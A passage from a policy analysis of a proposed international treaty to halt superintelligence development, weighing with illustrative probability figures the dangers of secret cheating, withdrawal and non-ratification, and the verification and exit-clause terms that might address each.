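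Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. For example, if China suspected that the United States had a secret data centre in Nevada, the American member would have to agree to the inspection. The host would also have to approve the inspectors. The procedure could work better against a country without a seat on the Council.

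The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the default. Under that convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. No member had requested one by the mid-2020s, so an easier procedure does not guarantee that governments will use it. The same group's other draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require only a majority of a fifteen-member council to approve an inspection. Neither superpower could block an inspection alone, which may make it harder to persuade them to join.

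A veto would at least be some evidence of cheating. In an invented example, a government puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 20%. A guilty rival would veto an inspection 90% of the time, and an innocent one 40% of the time, because the site might hold military secrets. After a veto, the chance of cheating rises to 36% (0.18 ÷ 0.50), which is a reason to investigate further but hardly enough to justify bombing a data centre.

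Even a government that is not cheating has good reason to be wary of inspection. An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Each extra check could reveal something of strategic value, but limiting checks to protect secrets would leave some doubt about compliance. Better AI tools for analysing the evidence would not solve this problem, because they would help inspectors find violations but also infer things they were not supposed to learn. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use any remaining doubt to demand more checks.

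The annual limit of 20 inspections could matter too. If intelligence agencies had a list of 60 equally suspicious sites, one of which held a secret cluster, a year's inspections would give them a one-in-three chance of finding it, or about 3% a month. The odds should be better in practice, because the agencies would have some idea where to look first.

### The odds of finishing unseen

At the chip speed and utilisation used earlier for a lawful exit, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days on 10,000 hidden chips and nearly eight years on 1,000. The size of the run is again an illustration. Some developers had passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025 without producing a superintelligence, so a real project would probably need a larger run or better algorithms. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take nearly eight years on 10,000 chips.

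Suppose partners have a 5% chance of discovering the project each month. The chance that they miss it for ten months in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

The 5% is invented, but a figure of that size could arise if a project employed 500 people and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing it in a given month. The chance that at least one of them did so would be 4.9%. For a project with 20 people, the monthly risk would be only 0.2%. This calculation ignores satellites and every other kind of evidence, and assumes that people decide independently, but it shows why large projects are harder to keep secret.

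The next table varies the monthly chance of discovery. Its last column shows how large the penalty would have to be, relative to the prize, to make cheating a bad bet over ten months. This assumes that a government keeps the whole prize if it finishes the project before its partners find it, and otherwise gains nothing and suffers the penalty.

| Chance of discovery each month | 10,000 chips, ten months: stays hidden | 1,000 chips, 95 months: stays hidden | Penalty needed to deter the ten-month project |
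|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 38% | 9.5 times the prize |
| 2% | 82% | 15% | 4.5 times |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 35% | Almost never | 0.5 times |
| 20% | 11% | Almost never | 0.1 times |

If the monthly chance of discovery were 5%, the penalty would have to be 1.5 times the gain from cheating. Few penalties could match what a government might hope to gain from a superintelligence it controlled. Raising the chance of discovery would do more good than threatening a harsher penalty. To catch nine out of ten secret projects within ten months, the partners would need about a 21% chance of discovering each one every month.

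History suggests a lower rate. A 2% monthly chance means an average wait of about four years, which is close to how long partners took to suspect the three arms control violations described earlier. Partners in an AI halt would have advantages that those governments lacked, including a register of chips and a right, at least on paper, to inspect undeclared sites. They would also look much harder if they believed that a single successful violation could kill everyone. But the three cases include only violations that came to light, so the true average for arms treaties may be longer.

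A government would have to gather chips and prepare a building before it could start training, and its partners might notice that work. If the preparations took a year at the same 5% monthly risk of detection, the chance of staying hidden until the end of the run would fall from 60% to about 32%. But delays by its partners would help the cheating government. If the partners needed three months to confirm a violation and stop it, they would have to detect a ten-month run within its first seven months, and there is a 70% chance that they would not.

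The risk of detection would also vary by project. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish the run in about 29 days, so the state's treaty partners would have to find it while it was being built. A site with 1,000 chips would be harder to spot but would need nearly eight years. Even if its risk of detection were only 1% a month, it would have just a 38% chance of staying secret that long. On these numbers, small hidden clusters are a tolerable danger as long as algorithms do not improve.

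### Secret research

The draft bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work that would undermine the monitoring, such as methods for training a large model outside declared facilities. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. A division of the technical body would decide which research the ban covered, and would allow some sensitive work under supervision.

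Researchers are the most visible part of this work because few people know how to do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to developing the most advanced models. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do the banned research or now work on something close to it. The interviewee's own government could sit in. Officials could also track where these researchers worked and place auditors in organisations whose permitted projects closely resembled banned ones.

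Watching scientists in this way has a precedent. An international centre set up in 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, partly to keep them from selling their skills to another country. AI researchers would have better-paid options than those scientists did, and many more people know something about AI. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000.

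A secret discovery might also show up when somebody used it. Inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs, and would allow only methods from an approved list. The technical body would also test some of the resulting models. Models that were better than their size and methods would suggest would be evidence that someone had made progress. These checks would be useful against companies that broke the ban but still declared their training runs, but a government that kept both the research and the training secret would submit nothing for inspectors to check.

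Advocates of a halt openly admit that verification of the research ban is weak. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, called it one of the plan's big question marks. He described the plan as throwing many methods at the problem and hoping that they work. He worried that the United States and China might each keep back some chips and a few top scientists for a secret project. The published draft similarly concedes that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large effort, but that an unfamiliar approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

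*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate ways to check compliance with a research ban. Some are aimed at secret projects, and others at declared organisations, the use of declared chips or the spread of knowledge. The paper ranks them by priority, based on an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, including the loss of privacy and how much development each one still needs. The list gives negotiators more options than the draft did, but nobody has shown that these methods would catch a determined government.

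#### How better algorithms weaken the limits on computation

The research ban matters because better algorithms would let a state do more with the same hidden chips. The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed for a given ability halved about every eight months. Their plausible range was five to fourteen months, which is equivalent to an improvement of between slightly more than fivefold and slightly less than twofold a year.

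The table shows how long 1,000 chips would take to match what a 10^26 FLOP run can achieve with present algorithms.

| Years of further research | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| One | 4 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Two | 2 years | 11 months | 4 months |
| Four | 6 months | 5 weeks | 5 days |

After two years at the middle rate, 1,000 chips could do almost what 10,000 can do now, so monitors would have to look for clusters a tenth of the size. To provide the same protection, the draft's threshold of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring everybody's computer would be wrong even if it were possible.

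The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds at once in an emergency. But the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either superpower could refuse.

Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that would cut the 290-day run on 10,000 chips to 40 days. Monitors would have time to adjust to steady progress, but perhaps not to a secret jump. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computation that tracking chips would hardly help.

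Research also takes time, and the partners might discover it. Suppose a state with 1,000 hidden chips did two years of secret research, improved its algorithms threefold each year, and then trained for eleven months. If the partners had a 5% chance of discovering the project each month, it would have about a 17% chance of finishing undetected, compared with less than 1% without the research. If a small research team faced a monthly risk of 1%, and the risk rose to 5% once training began, the chance would be about 46%.

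These figures probably overstate how fast a cheat could progress. The threefold rate describes a worldwide industry whose researchers published many of their ideas and tested them on enormous numbers of chips. A small team working in secret would have fewer ideas to draw on and little computing power for experiments. If it managed only a 1.5-fold improvement each year, then after two years of research the training run would still take three and a half years. But the team would start with everything researchers had published before the halt.

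Scher warned in his talk that the problem would be quite different once AI systems did most AI research themselves. Inspectors would then have to find out whether anyone was using existing models to design better ones, which is harder than counting researchers or spotting a large training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it obvious that the models then in use, which the draft would leave running, could speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. That judgement would be less reassuring if a halt began when models were more capable.

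### Would a government want to cheat?

All of this matters less if no government would try to cheat. Scher says that building a superintelligence, unlike building a nuclear weapon, is self-destructive. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over its enemies, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers along with everyone else. Scher and colleagues therefore describe a race to build one as "lose-lose" and call the incentives to cheat illusory.

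This is a strong argument for a leader who shares their view of the danger. A government that agreed to a halt would probably be frightened of superintelligence, since it would be giving up a great deal. Its scientists would probably be frightened too, so a secret project would be harder to staff and someone would be more likely to report it.

But the incentive is illusory only if superintelligence cannot be controlled, and a leader might think that it can. In an invented example, a leader values controlling a superintelligence at 1, keeping the halt at 0, and losing control at −10. Leaving aside the risk of discovery, cheating would look better to her only if she put the chance of keeping control above about 91% (10 ÷ 11). If she valued control at 10, the threshold would fall to 50%. Scientists who are eager to build the system could easily give a leader odds better than that.

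People who worry about AI can still want to be ahead in it. Anthropic, an American AI developer that favours talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, wrote that a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". It was arguing for tighter chip controls and discussing advanced AI in general, so this is not evidence that it would favour breaking a halt.

MIRI acknowledges that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Other states might then try to sabotage the project. If they doubted they could, MIRI says, they might abandon the halt and join the race.

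Even a leader who thought a superintelligence probably couldn't be controlled might cheat on the halt if she became convinced that her rival was cheating successfully. Keeping to the halt would no longer protect her country, because the rival would build a superintelligence anyway, and she might prefer to take the risk with her own engineers in charge. She could instead expose the rival or sabotage its project, but these options would be attractive only if she knew where the project was. Two frightened governments could therefore both end up cheating because each suspected the other. Good verification helps prevent this by giving an honest government evidence that its partner is honest too.

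The motive to cheat could also grow during the halt. The halt is meant to give researchers time to learn how to control a superintelligence, and they might make progress. Scher and colleagues would want a years-long record of success before anyone lifted the restrictions. A government that became convinced sooner that a superintelligence could be controlled would no longer see a secret project as suicidal, and it would know that its rival had read the same research.

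## Comparing the three dangers and drafting against them

A partner that cheats in secret is harder to stop than one that leaves openly, but secret cheating may also be less likely. To compare the two dangers, a government needs to estimate, for each, the chance that the partner attempts it in a given year and the chance that the other parties then fail to stop the partner from building a superintelligence. Multiplying these chances gives the yearly danger.

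The figures here are invented. Suppose a partner has a 5% chance of leaving the halt each year, and the others have a 20% chance of failing to respond in time. The danger from exit is then 0.05 × 0.20, or 1% a year. Suppose the partner also has a 2% chance of starting a secret project each year, and the project has a 60% chance of staying hidden until it succeeds, as in the earlier example of a ten-month training run. The danger from cheating is then 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2% a year. Cheating is the larger danger even though exit is two and a half times as likely.

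Together the three dangers come to about 2.2% a year, or about 20% over ten years and nearly half over thirty.

### How easily the order changes

Exit would become a larger danger than cheating if its yearly likelihood rose above 6%, or if the chance of a failed response rose above 24%. The same would happen if the likelihood of cheating fell below about 1.7%, or if the chance of it staying hidden fell below 50%. Nobody can estimate these numbers that precisely, so it means very little that exit comes out at 1% and cheating at 1.2%. Bigger changes are more informative. Each row below changes only one assumption.

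| What changes | Danger from exit | Danger from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| The partner is twice as likely to leave (10%) | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| The partner is half as likely to cheat (1%) | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| It leaves with its chips and the others respond slowly (60% fail) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| The others disable its chips before it leaves (5% fail) | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| Detection improves (35% of projects stay hidden) | 1.0% | 0.7% |
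| A small team is enough (90% stay hidden) | 1.0% | 1.8% |

A state's record mostly helps estimate how likely it is to leave or cheat. Whether its partners could stop it depends much more on the treaty's terms, so a state that is a tolerable partner under one treaty can be dangerous under another.

People will also disagree about what counts as stopping a state that leaves. By Finke's standard, a partner that restarts its own training in time has responded successfully, but Scher and colleagues would count the resulting race as a failure. If half of the successful responses in the example were restarts of this kind, they would put the chance of failure at 60% instead of 20%, and the danger from exit at 3%. Much of the disagreement over how to rank exit and cheating may be about whether superintelligence is controllable.

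The figure for cheating is also uncertain. Partners may find a project and still fail to stop it. If they failed to stop a quarter of the projects they found, the 60% would become 70% and the danger would rise to 1.4%. But some hidden projects would produce nothing, which would lower the danger.

Adding the risk of withdrawal to the risk of secret violation treats them as separate, but one state can do both. North Korea violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it announced its withdrawal. A state that left an AI halt with a secret stock of chips could train AI models much sooner than its partners expected from the official chip register. A government that suspects others of cheating can also decide to leave the halt and race instead.

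### The chance that no halt begins

Non-ratification does its harm before there is a halt to leave or violate, so it needs a separate calculation. Suppose a draft has a 60% chance of ratification by both superpowers. With the halt, the danger over ten years is 20%, as above. Without it, the danger is 50%. The overall danger is then

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%.

A stricter draft might halve the yearly danger, which would cut the ten-year figure to about 10%. If the strict terms also cut the chance of ratification to 40%, the overall danger would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50%, or 34%. That is slightly higher than under the looser draft, even though the stricter treaty would be safer once ratified. The stricter draft is the better choice only if its chance of ratification stays above about 45%.

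Oddly, the more a government fears a world without a halt, the more willing it should be to accept weak terms. If the ten-year danger without a halt were 90%, the stricter draft would need a little over a 50% chance of ratification to be worth proposing instead of the weak one. If the danger were only 25%, a chance of about 20% would be enough, so a less frightened government has more reason to hold out for a strict treaty. This assumes that the weak draft would reduce the danger to 20%. A halt that most parties ignored would be worth much less, and might lead people to think the problem was solved.

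Slow ratification also adds danger. A 50% danger over ten years is about 6.7% a year, so waiting eighteen months would carry a danger of about 10%. On these numbers, that is the same danger as in nearly five years of the halt itself.

### When each failure matters most

Withdrawal is the main danger when the departing state keeps usable chips and its partners respond slowly. If the partners need six months to respond and the state can train a model within a month of leaving, four months' notice leaves them a month late, while twelve months' notice leaves seven months to spare. If the chips were gone and rebuilding took years, even a short notice period might be enough. Scher and colleagues deliberately accept some of this danger. They let existing chips keep running under supervision because destroying the chips would deprive people of safe uses of AI, and they admit they may not have struck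 the best balance.

Cheating is the main danger when a small project can succeed or detection is weak. Both problems could get worse during a long halt, as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. Scher and colleagues saw an early sign of this in OpenAI's o-series models, which give better answers by doing more computation when someone uses them. Limits on training are less effective if more of an AI's ability comes from computation done after training.

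Non-ratification is the main danger when AI is developing fast and the deal depends on a legislature that might refuse, because AI would keep improving and chips would keep spreading while the parties waited.

The ranking of the three dangers can change over the life of an agreement. Non-ratification matters most at the start. Withdrawal becomes more likely after a change of government or when an outsider starts to catch up. The longer the halt lasts, the more time secret research has to produce results.

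### Why reducing one danger can increase another

Helfer describes exit clauses as a compromise between two problems. If leaving is easy, more states will join, and they may promise more, because they can get out if the treaty turns out badly. But they may also leave whenever keeping the promise becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will invest less in the treaty. In an AI halt, for example, a government that expected its rival to leave would be reluctant to give up its own chip factories.

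If a treaty is hard to leave, its parties can rely on one another more, but some states will refuse to join. Others will join and then break the rules if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Helfer argues that the best balance depends on the number and power of the parties and the problem the treaty is meant to solve.

A strict exit clause also helps by discouraging states that were never serious about complying from joining. Most treaties can go ahead without such states, but an AI halt would need both the United States and China, so a clause that kept either one out would defeat the purpose.

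States have left organisations that gave them no right to leave. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO soon afterwards. All of them returned within a few years. Helfer suggests that denying states a right to leave may not be the best way to promote cooperation. The World Health Organization could wait years for its members to return, but under an AI halt there might be only months to bring a state back.

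Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes a conjecture by political scientists that states build more flexibility into a treaty when the future is more uncertain. Few subjects are as uncertain as AI. If the conjecture is right, negotiators will want an easy exit from a treaty halting AI, where an exit could do the most harm.

#### When a strict exit clause produces cheating

The earlier figures show how a strict exit clause could fail. Suppose it reduces the chance of exit from 5% to 2% a year, and the chance of a failed response from 20% to 10%. The danger from exit falls from 1% to 0.2%. But if a third of the states the clause deters from leaving cheat instead, the chance of cheating rises from 2% to 3%, and the danger from cheating from 1.2% to 1.8%. The total danger then falls only from 2.2% to 2%.

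If half of the states deterred from withdrawing cheated instead, the total would be 2.3%, slightly higher than without the clause. The clause would have moved those states from withdrawal, which their partners stop 80% of the time, to secret violation, which they stop 40% of the time. Helfer calls a permissive exit clause a "safety valve" because it lets out states that would otherwise become habitual violators.

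The example probably exaggerates the effect for an AI halt. If the treaty barred withdrawal, a leader who wanted to leave because an election had changed the country's policy might have no interest in a secret project, and might be unable to hide one. But a leader who wanted to leave because a rival was close to superintelligence would be much more likely to cheat.

#### Strict inspection and ratification

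Inspection creates a similar problem, because the checks that would catch a cheat also expose an honest country's secrets. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but weakened its inspections. Before ratification, the Senate insisted that samples taken on American soil must not go to foreign laboratories. A law passed the next year lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

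Weak inspection can lose votes too, as it did for the nuclear test ban in the Senate. The INF Treaty, by contrast, passed quickly despite its intrusive inspections. So the chance of ratification may rise with stricter inspection up to a point and then fall. An AI halt might reach that point sooner than a missile treaty, because inspectors would examine private companies' code and data as well as military sites.

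The least demanding drafts avoid this argument by postponing inspection. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that Scher and colleagues later chose for training. But states would report their own large concentrations of chips, and would promise only to negotiate in good faith over independent inspections. A state could leave on six months' notice without giving up any chips. Both legislatures and governments that wanted to cheat would probably find such a treaty much easier to accept.

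Negotiators could also divide an AI halt among several treaties. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen, as it did with nuclear weapons, where the ban and the details of inspection are in separate agreements. A legislature could then approve the ban without settling every argument about access. But a state could also put off its inspection agreement for years, as North Korea did, so the ban on training should not count as fully in force for a state until its inspection agreement is also in force.

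### Choosing the terms

The table lists six choices a drafter could make. A choice that reduces one danger can still be bad if it increases another by more.

| Choice | Danger it reduces | Danger it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Exit | Cheating and non-ratification |
| Disabling chips on exit | Exit | Cheating and non-ratification |
| Fixed terms with renewal | Non-ratification, and exit during the term | Collapse when a term ends |
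| Obligations that begin together | Non-ratification by a state waiting for its rival | Delay, if one legislature is slow |
| Provisional application | Harm while legislatures decide | Easy exit, and less pressure to ratify |
| Inspections no suspect can veto | Cheating | Non-ratification |

#### Notice and chips

A longer notice period is useful only if the partners act during it. Miotti proposes that each state prepare an emergency plan for halting a dangerous training run and test it regularly. Parties to a halt could similarly prepare for a partner's exit by agreeing in advance who would negotiate, what sanctions would follow and when. This would shorten their response time without making the treaty harder to leave. But a very long notice period might tempt a frightened government to cheat. If it thought an outsider would overtake it in four months, it would have little reason to give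 twelve months' notice and wait.

A rule that a departing state loses its chips gives every party a reason to leave some undeclared from the start, so the rule would work best alongside a reliable count. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments use their intelligence services to estimate one another's computing power before the agreement takes effect. As a hypothetical example, if Washington estimated that China had two million chips and China declared 1.4 million, the two could argue about the missing 600,000 before either had stopped training. A real estimate might be too rough to reveal a gap of a few thousand.

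Scher and colleagues would also make membership valuable by cutting off non-members' access to AI chips and to the uses of AI that members could continue under supervision. This would give a country that buys its chips abroad a strong reason to join and stay, but it would matter less to a superpower that could make its own.

#### Fixed terms

A fixed term makes the promise smaller, which should help with ratification. It could also replace the right to leave, so that no state could lawfully withdraw before the term ended. Treaties often lack an exit clause. Helfer cites a study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 treaties, in which 40% of all the treaties and more than half of the security treaties had none. However, most of the 142 were bilateral, and a treaty without an exit clause does not necessarily forbid exit.

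When a fixed term ends, every party becomes free on the same day, which removes the advantage of giving notice first. But the halt then needs a fresh agreement each time. If each superpower had an 80% chance of agreeing to renew, and they decided independently, the halt would have a 64% chance of surviving its first renewal. A permanent treaty with a 5% yearly chance of exit would have a 77% chance of lasting five years. A fixed term looks worse on these numbers, though it might still be better if a permanent treaty had little chance of ratification.

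Finke warns that the renewal date would also give companies and other interested groups an obvious moment to lobby. Under Finke's proposal, a new organisation would spend the five-year term working out the conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties could extend the term by two years if they had not agreed on those conditions by then. Finke suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group of parties whose agreement would be enough, so that one state could not block progress.

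States would more readily sign a halt that ended unless everyone agreed to continue it, but a halt that continued unless everyone agreed to end it would be more likely to last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term and its members made it permanent in 1995, but New START expired. Drafters of a fixed-term halt should plan for it to expire, even if they hope members will make it permanent.

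#### Starting the halt

If all the main obligations begin on the same day, neither superpower has to stop first. But the entry-into-force clause has to name the right states. Miotti's proposed treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, so two countries with no advanced AI could bring it into force while American and Chinese companies carried on.

The two sides could also take the hardest steps together, in small portions. For example, each might hand over a tenth of its chips for monitoring every month and stop if the other stopped. Neither would fall far behind if the process broke down. The drawback is that both would still have unmonitored chips during those ten months, and could use the time to hide some.

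Provisional application would put the halt into effect before ratification, but it might also reduce the pressure to ratify, as it may have done with Russia and the Energy Charter Treaty. A time limit on provisional application, such as eighteen months, would help because legislators would have a deadline and could not claim that the halt was working well enough without their approval. But if they let the deadline pass, the halt would end.

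#### Inspections without a veto

The treaty could give each superpower a veto over some inspections but not all. The technical body could order, say, five inspections a year in each country, which nobody could block, and any others would need the Council's approval. Each government would know the most it might have to reveal in a year, but would have to assume that its most suspicious site would be among the first five inspected.

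Better information about where to look would make those five inspections more useful. Scher and colleagues mention that governments could pay whistleblowers as well as protect them, but warn that this could look like paying citizens to betray their country. A legislature might object to such payments more strongly than to the inspections.

### Two drafts for two partners

One hypothetical partner is prone to leave, with a 10% chance of exit and a 1% chance of cheating each year. A second is suspected of cheating, with a 5% chance of cheating and a 2% chance of exit each year. Neither represents the United States or China, whose records leave room to fear both exit and cheating.

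A treaty designed for a partner likely to withdraw would focus on what happens to that partner's chips. They could be kept in third countries from the start, or contain locks that several governments control. The treaty might forbid withdrawal for five years and would require long notice after that. Ordinary monitoring of declared facilities might be enough, since this kind of partner usually acts openly.

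A treaty drafted with a suspected cheat in mind would start with a count of chips and let inspectors visit some sites without permission. It would protect whistleblowers and perhaps pay them. It would also make withdrawal fairly easy, because a suspected cheat that announces its departure alerts its partners to the danger.

Suppose the terms against leaving cut the chance of a failed response from 20% to 5%, and the terms against cheating cut a secret project's chance of staying hidden from 60% to 20%. The table gives the total yearly danger from each partner.

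| Partner | Ordinary terms | Terms against leaving | Terms against cheating | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to leave | 2.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Suspected of cheating | 3.4% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Treaty terms aimed at the wrong failure remove little of the danger, and they could do worse than the table suggests. If terms against leaving led the suspected cheat to start a secret project in half the cases where it would otherwise have left, its total danger would be about 3.7%, more than under ordinary terms. A government that has misjudged its partner could therefore make itself less safe by pressing for the wrong terms.

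Using both sets of terms minimizes the danger from either partner, but only after ratification. To ratify them, legislatures would have to accept foreign control over their country's chips and foreign inspectors at its secret sites in the same vote.

The terms would normally apply to both sides. A state that expects to stay in the treaty would lose little by accepting locks on its chips, and one that expects to comply would risk only its legitimate secrets by accepting inspections. If one side mainly feared withdrawal and the other mainly feared secret violation, the first could accept stricter inspections in return for the second accepting the locks. If a government strongly resisted either term, that would be some evidence that it wanted to be able to withdraw or cheat, though it might only be protecting its companies or its military secrets.
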